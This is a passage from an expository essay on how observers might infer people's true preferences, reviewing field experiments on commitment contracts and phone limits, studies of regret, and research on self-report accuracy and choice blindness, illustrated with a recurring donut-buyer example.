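Scrolling on a phone may involve both kinds of problem. Suppose someone wants to spend less than thirty minutes a day on an app and thinks they spend twenty, but they spend two hours. An experiment modeled on Nielsen and Rehbeck's could show them their limit and their real total, then let them change their habits, raise the limit or leave both as they are. As a placebo, it could show other people a total that was already under their limit. If the person cut back after seeing the total, we would have good evidence that some of the scrolling was a mistake. If they had already known about the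 two hours, we would learn little from the same experiment about whether they want to be scrolling at midnight.

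## Field experiments on paying to restrict one's later choices

A commitment contract is a voluntary arrangement that people use to penalize or rule out one of their own later choices. If the donut buyer paid the shop at noon to refuse to serve them that evening, they would be backing "I wish I didn't want them" with money. They would seem to be acting on a meta-preference, because the payment makes sense only if they expect to want a donut and would rather not act on that desire.

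It also distinguishes the two buyers in the example based on Jeffrey's theory, because only the one who would rather skip the donut even while craving it would want the shop to refuse to sell it.

### A contract that only a tempted person should sign

Suppose a buyer judges at noon that eating a donut tonight would bring $3 of pleasure and do $4 of harm, for a net value of −$1. At the shop door, craving makes the donut seem worth $3 more, or $2 in total. A friend offers a contract that costs 25 cents, plus another $3 if the buyer eats a donut tonight. The table shows how each evening turns out, judged by the buyer's noon values.

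| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the craving | Eats the donut: −$1 | Walks past: −$0.25 |
| Feels no craving | Walks past: $0 | Walks past: −$0.25 |

Even at the door, the $3 penalty makes eating seem worth −$1 instead of $2, so the tempted buyer walks past and is 75 cents better off for having signed. Someone who feels no craving would walk past anyway, so they gain nothing by signing and should refuse to pay for it.

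The contract is less attractive if the buyer sometimes has a good reason to eat a donut. Suppose that on one evening in five a colleague is leaving, and sharing a donut is worth $5 even by the standards of noon. The buyer would then eat it and pay the penalty. The two options are now worth, on average:

Without the contract: 4/5 × (−1) + 1/5 × 5 = $0.20

With the contract: 1/5 × (5 − 3) − 0.25 = $0.15

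So even a buyer who fully understands the craving should refuse. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that when there is at least a moderate chance that the act won't be worth doing, people who understand their own temptation should usually turn down such penalties, and those who expect the most temptation should like them least. Yet many people in experiments accept them.

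### Gym members who signed up for more visits and for fewer

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who had averaged about seven visits in the previous four weeks. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The conditional payment offered no extra money, so its only attraction should have been the incentive to exercise. Many members also considered targets of 8 and 16 days.

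The researchers then made the opposite offer, such as $80 only if the member went on 11 days or fewer. They drew one question at random to determine each member's payment.

Among members, 64% took the contract for more visits at the 8-day threshold, 49% at 12 days and 32% at 16. But about a third took the contracts for fewer visits, and nearly half of those who took a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer at the same threshold. A self-control problem might explain why someone would want a push in one direction, but not in both. Members who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other.

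Careless reading doesn't seem to explain this. When Carrera and colleagues excluded the few members who failed a check on attention or understanding, demand for the "fewer" contracts fell only from 31% to 30%. Even the members who took both kinds understood the difference, since those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were likely to meet the higher target and unlikely to stay under the lower one.

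Random misjudgment can explain it, because mistakes about a yes-or-no offer don't cancel out. Suppose only 5% of people really want a contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer. The share who accept is:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

For nearly everyone, the possible mistake is accepting a contract, not refusing one. People who are especially bad at judging what a contract is worth will therefore tend to accept both kinds, which would produce the link between accepting one and accepting the other.

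Members may also have wanted to please the researchers, felt pressure to say yes, or assumed that nobody would offer them a worthless contract. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews recent tests of participants' wish to confirm an experimenter's hypothesis and concludes that its potential impact is limited. Misjudgment is therefore more likely to be the main cause here, though a general habit of accepting offers could still matter.

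### Why learning about the problem lowered demand

Without any incentive, gym members forecast an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues gave a random half of the members information before they chose. In the first round, these members saw a graph of their past visits, which had no effect. In later rounds, they also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week.

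The stronger version gave members more realistic forecasts and made them less likely to sign up for more visits. A member who realizes they will probably go eight times, not twelve, can see that the contract is likely to cost them $80. If signing up showed awareness of a self-control problem, demand should have risen instead.

Westphal (2024), in *People do not demand commitment devices because they might not work*, found something similar with volunteering. Correcting people's beliefs about their tendency to favor the present did not increase their demand for commitment contracts, because they accurately expected that they might fail even with one.

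A different measure showed that the gym members did want to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues offered them various rates of pay per visit, from $1 to $12, and asked how often they expected to go at each rate and what fixed sum they would value as much as each offer. Suppose a member's forecasts before and after a $1 raise in the rate average about 13 visits. Someone with no self-control problem should value the raise at about $13. If the member values it at $14.20, the extra $1.20 is what they would pay for the push to go more often.

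The average extra was $1.20, leaving out the step from no pay to $1, which social pressure may have inflated. The stronger information raised it by $1.36, from $0.66 among members who received none, even though it reduced demand for the contracts. Random errors can make this dollar measure too high or too low, so they tend to cancel in the average, but not in one person's estimate. A third of the individual estimates were negative, which would mean that the member wanted to exercise less. The method is therefore much better at showing that a group has a self-control problem than at showing whether the donut buyer does.

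Among individuals, a larger extra payment barely predicted who took the contracts. Members who wanted a contract didn't respond to it more strongly either. When Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-day contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits for members who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who hadn't. About 35% of the people who took up the contract missed the target, and the researchers estimate that offering these contracts left members worse off overall.

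### Savers who chose penalties that were too small

People can also want a restriction for the right reason but choose one that fails. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines and 913 people, most of whom were saving for expenses such as school fees or house repairs. Everyone made a savings plan. John then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits. Account holders set their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity.

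Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account opened one. On average, the offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos per person compared with a control group. But 55% of the people who opened an account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of these defaults came immediately after the account was opened, and most savers either stopped right away or completed the whole plan. Defaults caused by bad luck should have been spread more evenly over the months.

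John's explanation is that many savers knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. The donut buyer could make the same mistake. Suppose they expect the craving to add only $1.50, so that eating a donut will seem worth 50 cents at the door, and they choose a penalty of $1. If the craving actually adds $3, eating still seems worth $1 after the penalty, so they eat. They lose $2.25 in total, from the $1 harm, the $1 penalty and the 25-cent fee. Without a contract, they would have lost only $1.

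The data fit this explanation. Among people equally prone to favor the present, those who seemed aware of this tendency were less likely to open the account, but those who did open one chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. An observer who took default as proof that people never wanted to save could therefore be wrong about many of them. Signing up isn't proof of a sincere wish either, since some savers may have given in to a persuasive marketer, a possibility John also considers.

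Some people may pay for restrictions they don't need. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, tested this with a dull online task and tempting YouTube videos. People could pay for a chance to have the videos removed. Some buyers still had access to the videos, so the researchers could see whether they needed the restriction.

### From phone limits to 31% of social media use

People who sign gym contracts or open savings accounts with restrictions have to predict how the restriction will affect them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let people adjust a restriction as they went along. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. This use averaged 153 minutes a day.

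A random 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit as soon as they reached it. Most people could postpone a limit, but many had to wait 2 to 20 minutes first. The researchers encouraged participants to match the limits to their ideal use but didn't pay them to set any.

Even so, 89% set limits tight enough to matter, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time went to other apps. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

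Allcott and colleagues also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group's daily use was 56 minutes lower while the payments lasted, 19 minutes lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. The lingering effect suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their model starts with a definition of temptation. In advance, a person values x hours of use at u(x). When the time comes, they choose as if the value were:

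u(x) + γx

γ is the extra pull of each hour of use. The main estimate assumes that limits remove all of this pull and nothing else, so the direct effect of temptation is the 24.3 minutes a day by which the limits cut use in the first three weeks. People's response to the bonus suggests that it would take about $1.09 an hour to cut use by that much, which is the estimate of γ.

Habit makes the effect of temptation larger. The rate at which the bonus effect faded implies that a lasting cut of one minute a day eventually weakens the habit enough to cut another 0.49 minutes, which cuts another 0.24, and so on. The total effect of removing temptation is:

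24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

48 / 153 ≈ 31%

The limits alone account for about 16%, so about half of the 31% comes from the habit calculation. That calculation assumes that people's habits weaken under limits as they do under payments. If so, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits, or that people's motivation to use the limits faded.

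The estimate assumes that limits remove all temptation and have no other effect, which could make it too low or too high. People often postponed their limits, so some temptation probably remained, and its full effect would be larger than the estimate. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits at their stated ideal, so part of the reduction may have come from the researchers' encouragement. Participants had also chosen to join the study and were not typical of American adults, though reweighting the sample to resemble that population raises the estimate.

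The definition of γ rests on the normative assumption that the valuation people make in advance is the one that counts. Someone may plan in the morning to watch no videos because they have forgotten how tired they will be that night. Their evening viewing could then be a goal they failed to foresee, but the model would classify it as temptation, and the phone records would be the same in either case.

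Allcott and colleagues argue that the objections from the gym study apply less to their own. Participants kept setting and using limits for weeks rather than accepting one unfamiliar offer. Estimates of perceived self-control problems were even larger when based on the value people placed on the bonus, a method close to the one Carrera and colleagues prefer. People who used tighter limits were also more likely to say they wanted to cut down and to report signs of addiction. Afterward, people with limits reported a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use, although their happiness and life satisfaction did not clearly improve.

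*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a shorter account for policymakers, stresses that self-control problems affect people very differently, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It also warns that short videos have become far more popular since 2020, which may have changed how much of people's use is addictive.

### What newer studies of limits add

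A limit is weak evidence of a goal if ignoring it takes no money or effort. *SwitchTube*, a 2026 paper on restrictions that users can adapt, describes earlier findings that digital self-control tools generally cut screen time more when they are stricter. It contrasts stricter tools with Apple's Screen Time, which lets people easily ignore their limits. A donut buyer who set a limit and dismissed it every evening would have put very little money or effort behind the stated goal.

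Choosing one's own goal may also matter. Sachdeva and colleagues (2026) divided 149 volunteers into three groups for a 35-day experiment, according to ScienceAlert. Screen time fell more on average among people who chose their own target for reducing it. This could mean that their targets were closer to what they wanted, but people may also work harder at any target they have picked, even an arbitrary one.

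Some tools combine restrictions with rewards, which makes demand for them harder to interpret. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, tested an app that rewards university students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it reported better focus and attendance, but a student could have installed it for the rewards without rejecting their desire to use a phone.

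People will also pay for control that doesn't bind them. *The Impact of Behavioral Design and Users' Choice on Smartphone App Usage* (Timko and Adena, 2026) reports a field experiment in which design features meant to increase engagement doubled the time people spent on an app. When users could easily adjust those features, they spent less time on the app and were willing to pay more for it. This suggests that they wanted control over how the app influenced them, but some may have valued the freedom to change their minds.

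### When a restriction is better evidence than a remark

Suppose the donut buyer privately blocks their bank card at the shop and pays to renew the block every month for a year. An image-conscious donut lover may say "I wish I hadn't" as often as a health seeker does, but has little reason to pay for a block that nobody else sees. The renewals therefore distinguish the two, which more remarks to friends could not do. They also show that the buyer still wants the restriction after experiencing it. Some people do use restrictions repeatedly. Acland and Chow (2025) found in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* that about a quarter of players used voluntary limits, and that the median user of those limits did so about 60% of the time.

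Signing one contract at a friend's request is much weaker evidence. The buyer may be trying to look healthy, being polite or misjudging the terms, and the first two would distort a spoken answer just as easily. The friend could check by also offering a contract that penalizes the buyer for *skipping* a donut. If the buyer signs both, we learn little from either. If they sign only the one against donuts, we still can't be sure, because Carrera and colleagues found that gym members who took only the contract for more visits didn't value being pushed to exercise more highly.

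Another check is to ask people again in a different way. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) does this on a food-ordering platform with menus of different lengths. Participants report twice which menus they want, by ranking them, putting a price on them and choosing between pairs. If someone asks for the short menu under one method and the long one under another, a single request for the short menu is poor evidence that they want to avoid the dishes it leaves out.

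A refusal to sign is harder to interpret than an acceptance. The buyer may not want to give up donuts, or may want the freedom to share one with a colleague. They may also correctly expect to eat the donut anyway and pay the penalty.

Even a costly, private and repeated payment shows only what the buyer wants when away from the donut, so Bernheim and Rangel's question about which situation to trust still applies. The person with anorexia who ignores hunger as a firm policy might pay every month to have someone lock the kitchen, but their hunger still wouldn't be a mere impulse.

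## Studies of when people feel regret and what it tracks

A commitment contract records what the donut buyer wants before the craving starts. Regret comes after they eat the donut, when they know how it tasted and how they felt the next morning. This extra knowledge makes regret attractive as evidence, but it can also make it misleading, because people regret good decisions that happen to turn out badly.

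### A lost bet and a bad decision

Suppose a friend offers someone a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins $15 and tails loses $10, so on average the bet is worth:

0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50

A person who can easily afford to lose $10 takes a coin bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and the coin lands tails. They may say "I wish I hadn't" and mean it, but they would be right to take the same bet tomorrow. Their regret is evidence that they care about money, but not that anything went wrong in their planner. If heads instead wins $10 and tails loses $15, someone who takes the bet on a dare has chosen badly, even if the coin lands heads and they feel no regret.

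The lost bet causes regret about an outcome, which Armstrong distinguished from regret about an action. Psychologists call these "outcome regret" and "process regret," and only process regret suggests that the person acted on an impulse.

*When should we regret?* (McQueen, 2017) argues that people should take a regret seriously unless their values and the information they had at the time supported the decision, in which case they should try to shrug it off. In McQueen's examples, Sam, who loves new food, orders an exotic dish that makes her sick, and David, who knows he is an annoying drunk, orders a strong cocktail to impress his date, against his better judgment. Both wish they had ordered something else, but only David had reason to know better at the time, so only his regret suggests he acted on impulse.

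The same test helps when people's values change. Kim enjoyed finance at 25 but at 48 wishes she had become an environmental activist. Joe wanted to study music but took physics to please his parents. McQueen thinks Joe's regret is appropriate and Kim's is not, because only Joe went against what he wanted at the time. An observer who heard both complaints couldn't make this distinction without knowing what each person had wanted at the time.

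People also feel regret where McQueen thinks they shouldn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and thought we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. McQueen replies that a driver who did nothing wrong has nothing to reproach himself for. For preference inference, this disagreement matters less than the fact that blameless people often do reproach themselves.

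### Things done and things left undone

In 1994, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more at first and their failures to act more later. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of their biggest regret about something they had done and their biggest regret about something they hadn't done, and to say which bothered them more. Each person answered for one period and then for another. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated the study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum, each of whom considered only one period.

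| Sample and period | Regretted an action more | Regretted an inaction more |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, past week | 53% | 47% |
| Ithaca, whole life | 16% | 84% |
| Chicago, last few days | 58% | 42% |
| Chicago, whole life | 51% | 49% |

In both samples, regret over inaction was more common when people looked back over their whole lives than over the past week, by 37 percentage points in Ithaca but only 7 among the museum visitors in Chicago. Neither sample went from mostly regretting actions to mostly regretting inactions. The people in Ithaca were about evenly split between the two over the past week, and the museum visitors were about evenly split over their whole lives. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the visitors were children, who have had less time to miss opportunities.

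*Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three showed the original pattern, though more weakly. The fourth, which was later repeated in Chicago, showed no clear preference for either kind of regret in either period. Yeung suggests that "action" may have meant changing course in some of the studies but doing something in the fourth. If the donut buyer gets one every evening, skipping tonight's is both an inaction and a change of course.

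Gilovich and Medvec gave several explanations for the pattern. People do more to repair or make peace with things they did than with things they didn't do. They also exaggerate how well the option they passed up would have gone, and the worries that held them back come to seem less serious. An observer should be careful with regrets that grow for the last two reasons. Twenty years after turning down a job abroad because a parent was ill, someone may remember the job more vividly than the illness, even though the decision was a good one.

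Regrets also differ in how they feel. Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much. He later worked with the psychologists Gilovich and Medvec, who disagreed with him, and their paper *Varieties of regret* found that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. A system that only counted statements of regret would treat a wistful "I should have learned the piano" the same as a furious "I should never have sent that message."

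Even people's greatest regrets are often poor evidence of impulse. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016), people described the biggest regrets of their lives, which were on average about 22 years old. Of these regrets, 54% were about inactions, and only 57% went against the person's own rules for living. On average, people still rated the decision just below "somewhat" justified.

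### Guilt fades and missed pleasure grows

In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) studied choices between pleasure and restraint, like the donut buyer's. "Hyperopia" is their word for being too farsighted. They found that guilt over an indulgence fades with time, while the feeling of having missed out on a pleasure grows, so people come to regret their restraint more. Keinan and Kivetz's longer manuscript of *Repenting Hyperopia* describes the experiments in detail.

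In one of them, 63 airport travelers and park visitors recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall a time they chose work or a time they chose pleasure, from either the previous week or at least five years earlier. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Last week | Five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
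| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: feeling of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |

After five years, people clearly regretted choosing work more than choosing pleasure. The difference for choices made the previous week was too small to be reliable, and no group felt much regret on average. People also chose which memories to report, and the pleasures and sacrifices someone remembers after five years may not be typical.

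A study of winter breaks avoids that last problem because everyone judged the same kind of occasion. In it, 69 students rated whether they should have studied, worked and saved more over the break, or enjoyed themselves, traveled and spent more. Students thinking of the break that had ended a week earlier tended to say they had been too idle. Those thinking of the previous year's break tended to say they had had too little fun. Among 24 alumni looking back forty years, the regret about too little fun was stronger still.

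Keinan and Kivetz also asked 119 train travelers to imagine choosing between a chocolate cake and a fruit salad. If the choice had been yesterday, 33% thought they would regret the fruit salad more, compared with 70% if it had been five years ago. Hardly anyone remembers a dessert for five years, so these travelers may have been reporting a belief about how to live rather than a feeling they would have.

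An algorithm based on the rule that people regret their mistakes could therefore classify the same dinner differently depending on when people were surveyed. It could label the cake an impulse using answers from the next morning, but label the fruit salad an impulse using answers from ten years later. Similarly, if the donut buyer once refused to share a donut at a colleague's leaving party, the morning survey would record a success, but the later one might record that the buyer had acted out of joyless habit.

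Neither date is obviously the right time to judge the choice. The next morning, the buyer remembers why they made it, but may feel guilty only because of a strict upbringing. Ten years later, they can see how the choice fitted into their life, but may have forgotten their reasons or come to value different things, as Kim did. Bernheim and Rangel's question of which situation to trust therefore applies after the choice as well as before it.

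Regret also depends on the consequences of the indulgence. Keinan and Kivetz expect longtime smokers who become seriously ill, and compulsive shoppers who fall deep into debt, to go on regretting what they did. People will probably forget eating one donut, but probably not ten years of nightly donuts that ended in a diagnosis of diabetes. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, argue that choosing pleasure is a failure of self-control only if the choice violates a long-term goal and the person expects to regret it.

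### Regret over phones and social media

Studies of phone use measure regret within minutes or hours, so they avoid many of the problems of relying on memory. The newest, *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. When they closed a social media app, a survey asked how much they regretted the session and whether they had spent more time than they intended. Participants rated 1,445 sessions.

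Regret correlated about twice as strongly with running over the intended time as with the length of the session. In a statistical model that included both, the effect of length halved, while the effect of overrunning barely changed. This fits the idea that regret marks a gap between a plan and what happened. However, people reported their intentions only afterward, in the same survey, and someone who already felt bad about a session may have remembered intending a shorter one.

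In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) used software that asked 17 Android users why they were opening an app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, the users looked through the screenshots and rated their regret, covering 3,946 app sessions in all. They most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by those they had started to browse social media, and least regretted sessions they had started to get things done. Within social media apps, they regretted viewing recommended posts and comment threads more than messaging and searching.

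Their results suggest that overrunning or drifting from a plan matters less. When people opened a social media app to communicate and did only that, their average regret was 2.87 out of 7. When they also drifted into something else, it was 3.02. When they had meant to browse from the start, it was 3.95. People could do what they intended and still regret it, so a system that treated every stated intention as a goal would miss many of the sessions people disliked most. Drifting after opening the app to message someone may also matter less than other lapses, because the person has often sent the message by then.

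Regret also depends on what people gave up. Ahmed and colleagues found about 0.3 points more regret after sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., after adjusting for session length, perhaps because those sessions competed with sleep. Sessions that followed a work app also seemed more regrettable, but that difference could be due to chance. In interviews, some participants said they knew they were avoiding a task when they opened the app. Others lost track of time, including a woman who looked up to find that two hours had gone. The first group knowingly acted against another aim, while the second misjudged how long they were spending, and a regret rating of 6 out of 7 wouldn't show which had happened.

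Data on people's behavior was a poor substitute for asking them what they regretted. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on phone and smartwatch data to identify the sessions that a person would regret more than usual. Given one such session and one ordinary session, the model ranked them correctly about 74% of the time for people whose earlier ratings it had been given, and about 55% of the time for someone new. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

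Both studies measured regret while guilt over indulgence was fresh. If people regret scrolling the way they regret eating chocolate cake, the regret should fade. But if they come to see scrolling as the reason they missed evenings with friends, it should grow, as regret over missed pleasures did in Kivetz and Keinan's comparison.

### Glad of a bad decision

People can also fail to regret a clear mistake. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman considers a teenager who decides to have a baby now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited. Once the baby is born, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait. Harman argues that her gladness is reasonable but doesn't show she decided well.

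R. Jay Wallace takes this further in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that the mother's love commits her to affirming her child's life and therefore what made it possible, including her decision. She can't wish, on balance, that she had chosen otherwise, even if she still thinks the decision was unjustified. So "Do you wish you had done something else?" and "Was it a good decision?" can have different honest answers.

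Suppose the donut buyer met their spouse in line at the shop. They will never regret stopping there, though they may have broken a promise to themselves by doing so. If they had gone to the gym instead and met someone else, they would probably be just as glad they did. Since the buyer would probably be glad either way, an observer can't use that gladness to tell which choice the buyer had reason to make.

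A reader of *Normative assumptions* imagined a person with "hyperregret disorder," who presents the same problem in reverse. An observer who heard this person's regrets about the donuts they ate, but not their regrets about the donuts they skipped, would think they wanted to stop. This is a serious difficulty with our donut buyer, who buys one every evening and so has never had the chance to regret skipping one.

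To account for differences between people, Ahmed and colleagues counted a session as regretful only if its rating was above that person's median. A person who rated every session 7 would have no regretful sessions, which is sensible if the ratings carry no information. But a contented person who mostly answered 1 and occasionally 2 would have some, though they barely regretted anything. The method can identify the sessions that someone regrets more than others, but not whether any of them was a mistake.

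### What a learner would need to record

A system that learned from the donut buyer's regret would need more than the words "I wish I hadn't."

| What to record | A question for the buyer | The mistake it helps avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long ago did you eat it? | Treating fresh guilt or a distant sense of missing out as the final verdict |
| Object | Do you regret the donut, or how you decided to buy it? | Taking bad luck for an impulse |
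| Knowledge at the time | Did you know then what you know now? | Blaming a craving for a false belief about low-fat donuts |
| Alternative imagined | What do you wish you had done instead? | Taking a wish for a better donut for a wish to be healthy |
| Usual level of regret | How do you feel on evenings when you skip it? | Learning from someone who would regret either choice |

People rarely mention the alternative they wish they had chosen, so it is easy to overlook. A donut buyer who wishes they had walked home with a friend has told us they prefer the walk to the donut, but they may still prefer the donut to nothing. A helper that only blocked the purchase might leave them with neither.

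The system should also record the wording of its own question, because asking about regret can change what people choose. Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a choice between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Among students who first considered which prize they would regret choosing in ten years, 68% picked the magazine. Among those who considered how they would feel the next day, 34% picked it, close to the 40% among students who weren't asked about regret. If a helper stopped the buyer at the shop door, asking about regret tomorrow might lead them to skip the donut, while asking about regret in ten years might lead them to buy it.

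## Tests of how accurate and stable self-reports are

Because a question can change what the donut buyer chooses, an observer needs a way to judge the buyer's answers. A report is accurate if it matches something an observer can check, such as what caused a purchase or how much the buyer will enjoy a donut. It is stable if the buyer gives the same answer when asked again, even if their mood or the wording has changed. It has authority if it should count as the buyer's goal even when they act against it.

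A self-report can be accurate and stable without having authority about the person's goals. A buyer who says every morning "I'll have a donut tonight", and does, is making an accurate and stable prediction, but hasn't told us whether a donut is their goal. Experiments can measure a report's accuracy and stability but not its authority, which depends on a normative assumption. Still, finding that a report is wrong or changeable may give us a reason to trust it less.

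### Mistaken reasons

An observer might ask the donut buyer, "Why did you buy it?" The answer "I was tired and it was there" suggests an impulse, while "They're the best in town" suggests a goal. But such answers help only if people know why they do things.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often don't know what caused their own choices. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

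Another of their experiments suggests where such explanations come from. In it, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had made the passage more powerful. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Because these students had no experience of reading the description to draw on, Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on a general theory of what moves readers.

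If so, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and fits their theory. The donut buyer is probably right to blame the smell from the shop door, but if they also stop there because it is on the sunny side of the street, they might never suspect it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Critics have objected to some of their statistics and argued that researchers should ask when people know their own reasons, rather than whether they ever do.

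The stockings study measures how accurately people report the causes of their choices. We learn little from it about how accurately they report their goals, because the pairs were identical, so nobody had a good reason to prefer one. The donut buyer could be wrong about why they went into the shop but right that they would rather be healthy.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

The researchers in the stockings study could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any one shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed people the photograph of the woman they had not chosen and asked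 why they had chosen her.

People objected at once on only 13% of the 354 swapped trials. They noticed at most 26% of the swaps, even if we count everyone who said later that something had been odd. Most people explained the choice they hadn't made, and independent raters judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had chosen, so at least some of them still had access to their first reasons.

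Johansson and colleagues call this effect "choice blindness." Later experiments have found it with other kinds of choices, though at very different rates. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had just picked. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, used a computer to swap faces that participants in Singapore had chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers, as companies do to collect training data, and then showed them the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped color photographs in one experiment and black-and-white faces in another.

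| What people had chosen | Study | Swaps they reported |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | Wu | 9% |
| Faces on cards | Johansson and colleagues | 13% at once |
| Faces on a screen, Singapore | Taya and colleagues | 17% at once |
| Jam and tea | Hall et al. | No more than a third in total |
| Color photographs on a screen | Grassi and colleagues | 56% at once |
| Faces on a screen, Germany | Grassi and colleagues | 60% at once |

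A participant in Wu's study preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant defended it as specific and accurate.

Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are as blind to swaps as these rates suggest. After their experiments, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. In the photograph experiment, people correctly identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Ten of the 41 participants had reported none, and nine of these said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of them said they had knowingly made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. People's pupils also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they didn't object.

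The evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them is weaker for faces, which the original card trick used. People later identified only 29% of the face swaps they hadn't reported, and each wrongly picked about two other pairs. So most of the apparent blindness to swapped photographs was probably a failure to report, but with faces, many people may really have missed the change or forgotten their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also found that people notice more swaps than they report. Adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at once, but over half when an experimenter asked afterward.

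Someone who explains a choice they didn't make, just to avoid contradicting the experimenter, still knows what they chose, so their false explanation is a failure of honesty rather than self-knowledge. Either failure misleads an observer who believes the explanation, but the remedies differ. Making it easy to say "That isn't what I picked" would help a donut buyer who was only being polite, but not one who had lost track of their own choice.

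### Whether the false answer becomes true

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people who defend a face they didn't choose come to prefer it. Forty people went through the card trick and then chose between the same pairs again, with no further swaps. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time when the experimenter had handed them the face they chose, but only 57% of the time when the experimenter had swapped the faces. For swaps they hadn't noticed, the figure was 44%.

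The swap's effect on people's preferences doesn't always last. Taya and colleagues asked people to rate each face's attractiveness on the day of the experiment and about two weeks later. On the first day, the gap between the chosen and rejected faces was 0.91 standard deviations when people had seen their real choice and 0.38 when they had seen the swapped face. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect of the swap had disappeared. Only 25 people completed the later ratings, which is too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

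Shifts in political opinions seem to last longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with statements about issues such as schools and the environment. A tablet then moved some of their marks to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected only half of these changes. When they rated the same statements a week later, their attitudes had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had also explained why they held the false view. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

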